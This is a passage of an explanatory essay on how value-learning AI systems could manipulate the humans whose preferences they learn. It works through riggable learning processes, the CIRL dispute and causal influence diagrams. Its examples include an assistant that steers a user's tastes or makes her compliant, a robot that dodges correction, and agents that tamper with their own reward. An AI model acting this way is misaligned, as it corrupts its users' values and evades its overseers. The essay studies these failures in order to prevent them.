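# How an AI can corrupt the human whose values it learns, and how an uncorrupted human might be defined

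## The human an AI learns from, and what it means to hack one

In value learning, an AI system infers what to pursue from a human, instead of following a goal that its designers wrote out in full, as a more conventional system would. The approach is useful because people are bad at writing such goals down. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe what usually happens when they try. A designer starts with a simple scoring rule that looks roughly right, the system finds some behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted, the designer patches the rule, and the process starts again. Learning the rule from a person could avoid this repeated patching. But an AI that acts in the world can also act on the person it learns from, so it can change its own source of information about its goal.

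### What the AI learns, and from what

Researchers represent what someone wants with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. An AI that is given a reward function has to find the policy with the highest expected reward. A *value learner*, an AI that infers from a human what to pursue, also has to work out which reward function is right.

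An AI may learn a person's values by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward function that would make the person's choices reasonable. The AI may instead ask the person what they want and treat the answer as evidence about the reward function. Or the person may score or compare things the AI has done, and the AI then builds a model that predicts the scores of new ones.

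All of this evidence is indirect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may not report their preferences honestly, that the wording of a question can change the answer, and that behaviour is only a partial guide because people do not choose with perfect rationality. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video, rely mainly on behaviour. According to the paper, the industry has largely dropped ratings because they are worse than behaviour at predicting what users will do. That makes sense for a company that wants clicks, but predicting what someone will do next is different from finding out what they want.

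### The loop

People's preferences change, and sometimes the AI that is learning them causes the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences model those preferences as one fixed reward function. When the AI's actions change a person, that person behaves, answers or rates differently, and the AI treats the difference as new information about its goal. It then acts on that information, which can change the person again.

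Armstrong and colleagues formalize this loop by writing the learning process as P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function given h, the complete history of what the AI did and observed. In their setting, the reward function also scores h. The same history, which the AI's policy helps determine, is therefore both the outcome being scored and the evidence for which reward function is right. In a small example they mention, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user types the correct one, so it does better if it slips the user the password.

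The same thing can happen to someone's evenings. Suppose Marta has an assistant that can order supplies, hold back messages and choose what appears on the tablet by the sofa, and that has to learn how she wants to spend her evenings. At the start she paints. Painting is hard to help with because, although the assistant can keep the paper stocked, sometimes the picture goes wrong and Marta rates the evening badly. Videos are easier. One night the assistant shows her a clip about mixing greens, which she likes, and another clip follows it. By spring she spends most evenings watching the feed, and her brushes are in a drawer. When the assistant asks, she says that this is how she likes to unwind, and her ratings are good. Her behaviour, answers and ratings now all fit a reward function that the assistant is very good at satisfying, so nothing in the recent record looks like a failure.

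Carroll and colleagues tell a similar story about Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health brings more reward than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her fast food and endorses the way she got there, but when she gave the instruction she would have found this outcome horrifying. Both stories are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often real systems behave like this, but they do show why an AI might. As Yudkowsky writes in *User manipulation*, a system that takes instructions from users will by default forecast greater success where the instructions are easier.

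### Ways to change a person

The most familiar route is *false beliefs*. A salesman falsely tells a customer that her boiler is about to fail, and she buys a new one, though she cares about warmth and money just as she did before. *Selected truths* can have the same effect. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family albums before he divides his fortune among his grandnephews. He will not get through all of them, so whoever picks the photographs on top has considerable influence over the will, even though every photograph is genuine. Directing someone's *attention* requires no claim at all. Supermarkets put sweets beside the till, where customers see them while they wait but learn nothing new about them.

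*Pressure* works on the will more than on belief. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of a fitness coach who shames a client about her body. The same coach may also cite sound evidence about exercise, which is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues think rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. *Flattery* is gentler, as when a shop assistant tells every customer that the jacket suits them. Someone who consults an AI all day, and often hears from it that their judgement is good and agrees with the AI's, may end up approving whatever it suggests.

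*Habit* changes people through what they do. Someone who has a biscuit with their coffee every day for a month starts to miss the biscuit. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which preferences grow out of behaviour, so a system that aims only at behaviour can still shift preferences. *Changed circumstances* are easy to overlook because nobody has to talk to the person. When a bus route closes, a passenger starts driving, and after a few years perhaps dislikes buses. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of organ donation, where making people opt out instead of opting in greatly increases registrations, because leaving a default takes effort. Marta's assistant could change her circumstances by letting the paint run out.

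In *direct change of values*, the aim from the start is to make someone care about different things. Regiments and religious orders do this openly to their recruits. An assistant could attempt it by persuading Marta, over months of conversation, that amateur painting is a vanity.

*Drugs and surgery* act on the brain directly, without giving the person reasons. After several drinks, a bad idea can look attractive. Surgery can also change what someone likes. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, report on Mr. B., a man of about sixty who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that processes reward, and his symptoms eased a great deal. About six months after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and became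 devoted to Johnny Cash. He stopped playing the Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, which he had listened to for decades. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites. This is one patient, and Mantione and colleagues allow that his new self-confidence may have influenced his taste. Even so, his taste came and went with the current, which is hard to explain by his having reconsidered the music.

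### Side effects, and answers that are not values

Mr. B. became a Johnny Cash fan as an unintended effect of his treatment, and much of the influence that AI systems have on people may also be unintended. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward during training. It has an intent if one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. A system may not act on an incentive, for instance because training was too short for it to learn how. Influence can also occur without such an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative phrases from the internet text it learned to imitate. The designers need not want the influence, whether or not the system has an incentive for it. Similarly, Franklin and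 colleagues note that commercial platforms try to change what users click on, and they call the resulting change in preferences an externality, the economist's word for a side effect that falls outside the transaction.

Marta's assistant may have planned her whole slide towards the feed, or it may have started the slide by accident when it showed her the clip about greens because she was painting a tree. Her evenings look the same either way, but the difference matters to an engineer because removing the AI's reward for changing Marta would only prevent the planned slide.

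It also matters how deep the change goes. Suppose the assistant asks late in the evening whether it should put on something relaxing, and Marta says yes to be rid of the question. Her answer has changed, but she values painting as much as she ever did. The assistant could get better evidence of this by asking her in the morning or noticing what she packs for a holiday. The user who typed a password that the algorithm had supplied was in the same position. But if Marta has come to love the feed, even careful questioning will not recover her old value, since her answer is now accurate. A false belief is an intermediate case. If the assistant tells her that her paints are toxic, she will stop using them, but she would probably start again if she learned the truth.

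Removing an influence and seeing whether the person reverts may not show whether their values changed or only their answers. Mr. B.'s taste went back as soon as the battery died, yet there is no obvious reason to say that he was only pretending to enjoy the music while the current was on. A change that outlasts its cause is also ambiguous, because it may be a lasting injury or something the person has learned. Carroll and colleagues (2024) avoid sorting these cases by putting preferences, beliefs and emotions together in a single "cognitive state", defined as anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does. That is reasonable for the mathematics, but anyone applying it to Marta will still want to know whether her preferences, beliefs or emotions changed.

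### Changed from what?

A *hacked human* is one whose beliefs, values or answers an AI has changed in a way that disqualifies them as evidence of what the human values. Most of the difficulty is in saying which changes do this. Calling Marta hacked implies that she has departed from some condition in which her choices would have counted as evidence, so a definition of hacking has to specify that condition.

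Changing a person is not enough to count as hacking them, because people also change through learning, friendship and argument, and few would want to be without those. If a friend had got Marta interested in film, and she had given up painting for it, hardly anyone would say that the friend had hacked her. In their 2023 paper, Carroll, Chan and their co-authors make the same objection to measuring harm against a person's initial state, because that measure would count against a news service that left its readers better informed.

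The formal structure of a case does not settle whether an AI's influence is acceptable either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer, while Bob the believer wants always to see it, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best according to both sets of preferences. Most people will readily side with Bob as he is now, but Carroll and colleagues note that one can retell the story, without changing the mathematics, so that the AI's influence looks welcome. Marta's case can also be reversed. If she began with the feed and the assistant drew her towards painting, many people would approve of its influence.

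Forbidding certain techniques is not enough either. Armstrong grants that an AI could probably learn to recognise and avoid trickery, threats and slanted information. But he worries about an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation, because it would not need those techniques. In a variant of his story, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes one good, so he asks the valet to educate him. The valet can dwell on administrative costs, health or animals. Each choice would shape the values the billionaire ends up with, and each is consistent with the vague values he started with. Armstrong concludes that one has to judge the result against some idealised version of what it should have been, and that this is most of the work of establishing human values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher,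 disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that one can ask what the AI is trying to achieve in the conversation without first settling what the outcome should be.

It can also be unclear which of a person's selves has the verdict that counts. In another version of the story, the billionaire is going senile, half knows it, and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is badly wrong about what he was like then. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was. In extreme cases the earlier self seems to have the better claim. The essay *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* gives the example of a pill that would make anyone who took it want to murder people, and enjoy it. A person holding the pill can and should refuse it, however happy their later self would be. The case of Alice and her fast food is less clear, and Marta's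 is less clear still.

The *reference human* is the version of the person that the designers tell the AI to serve. The candidates are the person as they were before the AI acted, as they would have been had it done nothing, and as they would be after more information and reflection under good conditions. Other proposals are based on how the person changed.

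## Checking whether the AI gains by changing the human

A designer can often tell from the written goal, before building anything, whether an AI would gain by changing the person it serves. In *User maximization*, Yudkowsky gives a quick check, which is to see whether the user's response appears in the quantity the AI is to maximise. His example is an AI that chooses whichever policy makes it most probable that the user's instructions are carried out. If the instructions are a constant outside the formula, the AI can raise that probability only by getting better at following them. If they are a variable inside the formula, the AI can also raise it by getting the user to give easier instructions, which means the designer has told the AI to optimise the user.

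Marta's assistant fails this check because it aims for high ratings of her evenings, and her ratings depend on her tastes, which the assistant can change. A goal such as "keep the paper stocked" passes because it doesn't depend on anything Marta feels or says. But most goals that make an assistant worth having depend partly on a person's response, since people want help that suits them. The check therefore finds where trouble could start, but numbers are needed to work out how much the AI would gain and which way it would push the person.

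### Rescaling the goals

Armstrong has described the usual mistake. A designer who wants an AI to satisfy human preferences lists some candidate goals, and for each of them adds a term that means "achieve this goal, if the human agrees to it". With two candidates, u and v, the AI maximises

I_u · u + I_v · v

where I_u is 1 if the human asks for u and 0 otherwise, and I_v does the same for v. The human's answer is a variable inside this formula.

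The numbers in this example are invented. Let u be evenings of painting and v evenings with the feed. The assistant can score 10 if Marta asks for painting and 100 if she asks for the feed. Left alone, she asks for painting with probability 0.9. The assistant can persuade her to ask for either one, but doing so lowers its score by 0.2. The last column shows the same choices after the designers rescale v so that the best possible evening with the feed counts for 5.

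| What the assistant does | v worth up to 100 | v worth up to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Marta alone | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 |
| Persuades her to ask for u | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 |
| Persuades her to ask for v | 100 − 0.2 = 99.8 | 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 |

Although Marta is the same in both columns, the assistant does best on the original scale by pushing her towards the feed, and on the new scale by pushing her towards painting so that she never asks for the feed.

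If the assistant could not influence her, the rescaling would make no difference. It would hear her request and do its best to fulfil it, and the best evening with the feed is the same whether it counts for 100 or for 5. (This assumes that the assistant hears the request before it has to act. If it must act first, the scale matters even to an honest learner, which has to weigh a possible u against a possible v.) This suggests testing a design by rescaling the candidate goals in ways that ought not to matter and checking whether the AI treats the human differently. If it does, something is wrong with the design.

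Choosing the scale well is an unreliable way to fix the design. With these numbers, the assistant leaves Marta alone if the feed's maximum value is between 8 and about 10.2. That range exists only because persuasion takes effort, and it shrinks to a single point, 10, as that effort falls to zero. The range would also move whenever the assistant got better at one of the two activities.

The rescaling test works when the AI would turn the person into what Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic, someone with a particular set of values the AI picked because they are easy to satisfy. Which fanatic the AI prefers depends on the scale, so changing the scale exposes the manipulation. But the AI could also turn the person into a yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests. Suppose this also lowers the AI's score by 0.2. On the original scale, the assistant makes Marta compliant, suggests the feed and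 scores 99.8. On the new scale, it makes her compliant in exactly the same way, suggests painting and scores 9.8. Comparing what became of Marta in the two cases would show no difference.

A careful tester could look at what Marta then asks for, since her requests do differ. That helps less if she never asks for anything and only approves of each evening once it is over. An AI that does not yet know which goal will be easiest has a reason to prefer a yes-man to a fanatic, because it can decide later what to suggest.

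### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

We might avoid all this by having the assistant treat Marta's request as evidence of what she wants, rather than as what determines it. The assistant would then gain nothing from forging a request, just as a doctor gains nothing from heating a patient's thermometer.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) follows this idea. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that such games assume the person knows their own goal and the system has to learn it through their interactions.

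Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that CIRL does not remove the AI's incentive to manipulate the human. CIRL describes the human as an agent that knows the reward function, but does not specify how a real person's behaviour relates to that function. An AI that assumes people are perfectly rational could force someone to confirm a reward function that is easy to maximise, and under that assumption the confirmation would be correct. Armstrong thought that giving the AI a more detailed model of human error would not help, because the AI would then gain by changing what it counts as bias and knowledge to support the easy reward function.

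Christiano and Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, disputed this in the discussion below the post. Christiano accepted that a careless design goes wrong, and cited an example from his essay on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. A delivery robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting a parcel at home and 40% to the office. It maximises reward according to its current best guess, so it sets off for the house. The route passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot, they may redirect it to the office, which its current reward function rates as worse. So the robot takes an inefficient detour to avoid being seen.

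Christiano offered two remedies. The robot could learn that users dislike being avoided, the same way it learns anything else about them. Or the designers could permanently define its goal as the user's utility function, as inferred from everything the robot will ever observe. With that goal, a correction at the restaurant would be useful to the robot.

Armstrong replied that the second remedy depends entirely on how "the user wants home delivery" is defined. If it means "the user says so when asked", and the trip to the office takes more energy, the robot will get the user to say so. This is the formula I_u · u + I_v · v again. Christiano answered that nobody would naturally write the definition that way. They would instead write a model in which a person's preferences are fixed before the AI does anything and cause what the person says. An AI with such a model either recognises that it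 caused the answer, and so learns nothing from it, or fails to recognise this, and so has no reason to cause it. Christiano said that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior" (a Bayesian agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability). He allowed exceptions if the designer dictates how the AI should update on what it observes, instead of giving it a model, or uses a model in which the AI's actions affect the preferences themselves.

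In Taylor's example, an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving it to them is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. Whether or not the AI gives them heroin, they will then say whether they like it, and the AI believes they will be right 80% of the time. Giving heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI gets the same information without giving it, so it doesn't give it. But the AI wrongly expects that the person would probably say they dislike heroin even after taking it.

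Armstrong objected that a capable AI would know what heroin does to people. Taylor then wrote out the design she thought he had in mind, in which the AI uses one model to predict what people will do and another to infer what they want. Under this design, the AI in her example reverses its decision and gives heroin. The first model predicts that anyone who takes heroin will ask for more. The second still treats the request as a report that is right 80% of the time, so the request raises the probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%, and giving heroin now has an expected value of about 2.3. But the two models contradict each other, because the second had assigned such a request a probability of only 44%. Taylor said that, as far as she knew, no one had advocated such a design as a good way to learn human values.

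Armstrong denied that this was his design. An AI can assume that people always choose rationally, predict correctly that someone on heroin will want more, and avoid any contradiction by concluding that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. This seems right, but it changes the complaint. Such an AI believes before it acts that forced heroin is good for people, so from its own point of view it isn't forging evidence. The complaint is now that the AI has a terrible theory of what people want, which happens to lead to the same act.

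Christiano and Taylor have the better case on the narrower question of whether CIRL, as defined, rewards the AI for manipulating its own learning. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues agree with them in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), classing CIRL as "direct learning", in which the AI's reward depends on what the user intends and the user's data are only evidence of it. But they also confirm much of Armstrong's worry. The AI never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how the data relate to it, and the designer has to specify a model of that relationship. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors suggest deriving the model from the assumption that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of the goal, but Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption does not describe data the AI has tampered with. Christiano himself called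 specifying such a model very difficult.

A related argument about switching AI systems off has the same gap. In the Off-Switch Game, a model of human–AI cooperation, the AI defers to people because it is uncertain about their preferences. Neth (2025) points out that an AI might not value learning, or might value it and still fail to learn what people prefer.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

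The 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues expressed much of this dispute in formal definitions. It defines a learning process only by its probabilities P(R | h), whether these come from a careful Bayesian model or a crude rule, so the same test applies to any design.

After a complete history, the process yields an expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates, each weighted by its probability:

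e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R

The process is *unriggable* if, whatever has happened so far, every policy gives the same average of e(h) over the histories it might produce. Otherwise it is *riggable*. In Marta's case, the process is riggable however u and v are scaled, because leaving her alone gives an expected reward function of 0.9u + 0.1v, and persuading her gives v alone. The process is also riggable in the yes-man case, because once Marta agrees to everything, what the assistant "learns" depends on what it suggests.

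A stronger property concerns where the answer comes from. Let μ stand for the environment, meaning the background facts that the AI's actions do not determine. A process is *uninfluenceable* if these facts fix the probability of each reward function and the AI only works out which facts hold:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with an envelope. An AI that has to maximise the reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what it says. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the AI can write the contents itself. (It might instead refer to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, which repairs the process but raises difficulties of its own.)

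An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Someone investigating a question of fact cannot expect the evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have changed those beliefs. The average of the AI's later beliefs about μ, taken over everything it might observe, therefore equals its present beliefs, whichever policy it follows. Christiano had relied on the same property in 2016, when he said that learning is unbiased if it forms a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value is its present value.

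The paper's running example is a child who lets one parent's answer decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. The learning rule is the same in both cases and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ, so a designer cannot tell from the rule alone whether an AI will be able to rig the process.

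Now suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because background facts don't fix the right career. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. If background facts fixed the right career, it would have to be both, which is impossible.

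An AI can do damage without shifting the expected reward function. *Uninfluenceable agents* describes an agent that can wait for a human to confirm the right reward function or pick one at random, with equal odds either way. Suppose Marta's assistant gives equal probability to her wanting painting or the feed tonight. Asking her takes time, so it tosses a coin and treats the result as her preference. The expected reward function is half painting and half feed whether it asks or tosses, so the process is unriggable. But the result of the toss doesn't depend on what Marta wants, so half the time she gets the activity she didn't want. Armstrong had made a similar point to Christiano in 2016, citing Taylor's example of an AI that forces the human to answer a question at random.

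In a worse example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that the AI ends up with the reward for a white victory is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The AI will still make the swap, because deliberately losing is much easier than winning.

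Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided we may change the set of possible environments. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an intuitive version with a ghost. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. With the right odds, everything the child might hear is exactly as likely as before, but the child now has a single fact to discover, which is what the ghost thinks.

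The result is weaker than it may sound, because the two processes match in their probabilities but not in what their answers mean. In the paper's construction, the right reward function in the world where both parents say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended. The theorem also covers the assistant that tosses a coin, although the toss still gives no information about Marta.

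If a process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, new evidence can make it riggable. The child's process is unriggable only because the child thinks that "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. If the child finds the mother's diary, the two probabilities will probably become unequal, and the child will then have a reason to prefer asking one parent. Similarly, if the assistant notices that Marta has bought a new brush, the coin and the question no longer give the same odds. The ghost's diary would not cause this problem, because it would change what the child expects to hear from both parents equally. So a designer should not rely on an AI's beliefs happening to balance.

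### Accepting less of everything

A riggable process can also lead an AI to choose an outcome that is worse by every standard it might adopt. In another invented case, the assistant has two candidate reward functions, R1 and R2. If it leaves Marta alone, the evening scores 3 by R1 and 10 by R2, and the assistant learns R1, so it counts the evening as 3. If it pushes her, the evening scores 2 by R1 and 9 by R2, and the assistant learns R2, so it counts the evening as 9. It therefore pushes her, which makes the evening one point worse by both reward functions.

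Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They produce it in the career example by subtracting 1 point if the child asks the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 it would get by asking the father. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the AI to make one. A relabelling stretches, shifts or mixes the candidate reward functions without changing the structure of the learning process. Rescaling the feed from 100 to 5 was a simple case of relabelling. So a riggable design may currently behave well because of the numbers its designers happened to choose.

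They tested the career example on simple agents that learned by trial and error on a grid of twelve squares. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lay one step to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lay one step to the south. The father stood next to the starting square and the mother two squares away on the other side. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the agent's score. An agent that asked nobody counted both careers as equally likely to be right. They scored the agents as if the mother's answer were correct.

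One agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walked to the mother and back before collecting the money and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. It already knew her answer, but its reward function changed only when it heard her say it. Another agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 (half of the banker's reward, minus the penalty for one step). Under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have confirmed, it scored −0.1. Like Christiano's delivery robot, it did better by its own estimate if nobody corrected it.

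When all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the process was unriggable but influenceable, and the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but received 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent that treated the mother's answer as the fact to discover both expected and received 5.0.

These agents are far too simple to show what large trained models will do to their human raters, which is a separate empirical question. But they show that the odd behaviour does not require cunning, since the agents learned it by ordinary trial and error because the learning process rewarded it.

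### Following the arrows

A real product has far too many histories for anyone to write out P(R | h). A *causal influence diagram* requires less detail. It is a drawing in which squares stand for the AI's decisions, diamonds for the quantities the AI maximises and circles for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the AI knows when it decides.

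In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams to find *instrumental control incentives*. Suppose the AI had decided differently, but the change could affect its reward only through some variable X, such as the user's opinions. If its expected reward would then differ under every optimal policy, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that it controls X as a means of getting reward. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if its arrows lead from a decision to X and from X to a reward.

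Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The path from posts to reward therefore runs through the user's opinions, and the system may gain by changing them. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the system's decision to them, so the system has no incentive to change them.

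Everitt and colleagues remove the path by changing the reward. They now reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing those opinions no longer increases the reward, though the system still gains by choosing posts that the original user would have liked. This works only if the model predicts how the original user would behave. If the designers trained it on people who had already scrolled through a polarising feed, its predictions would include the feed's effect. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the system had offered that post alone.

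The same approach would suit Marta's assistant if its reward were based on a model of the tastes she had before it arrived. The analysis deliberately ignores side effects, so the assistant could still change her by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) extends the diagrams to "delicate state", its term for parts of the world that the AI should have no incentive to control.

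A path in the diagram does not prove that the incentive exists. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. If Marta's tastes had no effect on her ratings, the path would be harmless. A diagram can therefore only rule incentives out, and it does not show which of two incentives is stronger. It is also reliable only if the designers have drawn every arrow that exists. They know the arrows that follow from what they are rewarding, but they could easily miss those that depend on facts about Marta, such as whether a change in her sleep affects her patience with painting.

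The reward-tampering paper connects the diagrams to learning with a small example in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and certain other squares let the agent alter it itself. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives will switch on the reward for both rocks and diamonds and collect both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds.

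In the diagram for the direct learner, every path from the user's data to the reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent can benefit from the data only by using them to choose those actions, so its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. This conclusion depends on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. It assumes that the user's data don't affect the rest of the world or enter into the reward, and that they carry no information about how the world works apart from what the user wants. If Marta's answers also decided whether her sister came to visit, the assistant could have another reason to influence them.

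Even the incentive to get better information can lead to bad behaviour. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates the user. Engineers already build milder forms on purpose. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer a person into situations where the person's behaviour reveals more about their goal. Such a robot doesn't need to change what the person wants, but someone repeatedly made to choose between two jars so that a machine can learn their preference might reasonably object.

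### A learning process has to come first

These tests apply to a learning process that somebody has already specified, and a process can pass them all without being good. Suppose the designers let the result of last Saturday's football match decide whether the assistant promotes painting or the feed. The assistant cannot change the result, so the process is uninfluenceable and no path runs through Marta's tastes, but the process has nothing to do with what she wants. To do better, the designers have to say which facts about Marta determine the right reward function and what counts as evidence of those facts, including what counts as asking her. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that even their small example needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", and that designers of an uninfluenceable process would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

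There may be no complete set of facts about what a person values. In the discussion below *Uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter contrasts two views of value learning. On the optimistic view, a person's true values are a fact from the start, as CIRL assumes, and the AI only has to discover them. On the pessimistic view, people work out their deepest values over time by reflecting, so the facts are incomplete at the start and the AI has to interpret the person instead. The commenter thinks that many everyday preferences do exist at the start, but that preferences about the long-term future probably don't, at least in enough detail to act on. Marta presumably already liked painting when the assistant arrived, but there may have been no fact yet about what she would think of a world in which machines could fill every evening perfectly.

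If the pessimist is right, a designer may want Marta's later thoughts to count. But the assistant's actions will affect those thoughts, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify, but do not offer one. The definition also counts welcome influence as rigging. If Marta asks the assistant to teach her about film, and her better-informed taste then counts as what she wants, the expected result depends on whether it teaches her.

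## Measuring how far people can be steered

An image classifier can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still mislabel an elephant as a clock after someone changes the pixels so slightly that people take the change for noise. Researchers call such a picture an *adversarial example*. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, argued in an online discussion that human values probably have the same weakness. He had earlier thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The analogy with adversarial examples led him to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and behave badly in much of the space around it. If so, an AI that searched widely for whatever makes Marta approve would have many inputs outside that region to try.

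Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He argued that people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, so they should be able to notice when an input is misleading them. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong outside familiar environments, but he wasn't sure the same was true of explicit reasoning, which has worked well in a world very unlike the one humans evolved in. Classifiers, by contrast, fail on adversarial examples that are very close to pictures they already handle correctly.

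Dai answered that reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. He granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought this check often works against other humans, though he suggested cults and Nazism as cases where it had failed. He doubted it would hold against a stronger optimiser. Shah agreed on balance that such persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist.

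In a related discussion, someone objected that reflection is dangerous and gut instinct is the safeguard, because gut instinct is what leads people to reject a grand theory of society that recommends killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that gut instinct is trained by experience on a very narrow range of cases, so it would be a poor guide to whether one may switch off a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident.

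Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by standards they would themselves endorse, and thought few researchers would deny it. He asked what else the analogy with machine learning contributes, since the problem and its remedies look quite different for people. For example, a person can look at the doctored picture and see that it still shows an elephant, but as another commenter pointed out, there is no obvious equivalent for values, because a person's values are supposed to be the standard. Dai answered that outside the region where our values make sense, they give something like random verdicts, which we shouldn't treat as what the person really wants. That is plausible, but somebody still has to say where the region ends, and the analogy doesn't help with that. Experiments can at least measure how far an optimiser can move people, and in what respects.

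### Steering choices in simple games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) report the experiment that comes closest to attacking a person as one attacks a classifier. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, using records of people doing the task normally. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this simulated person, rewarding the adversary whenever the simulated person behaved as intended. Finally, they had the adversary play against real volunteers.

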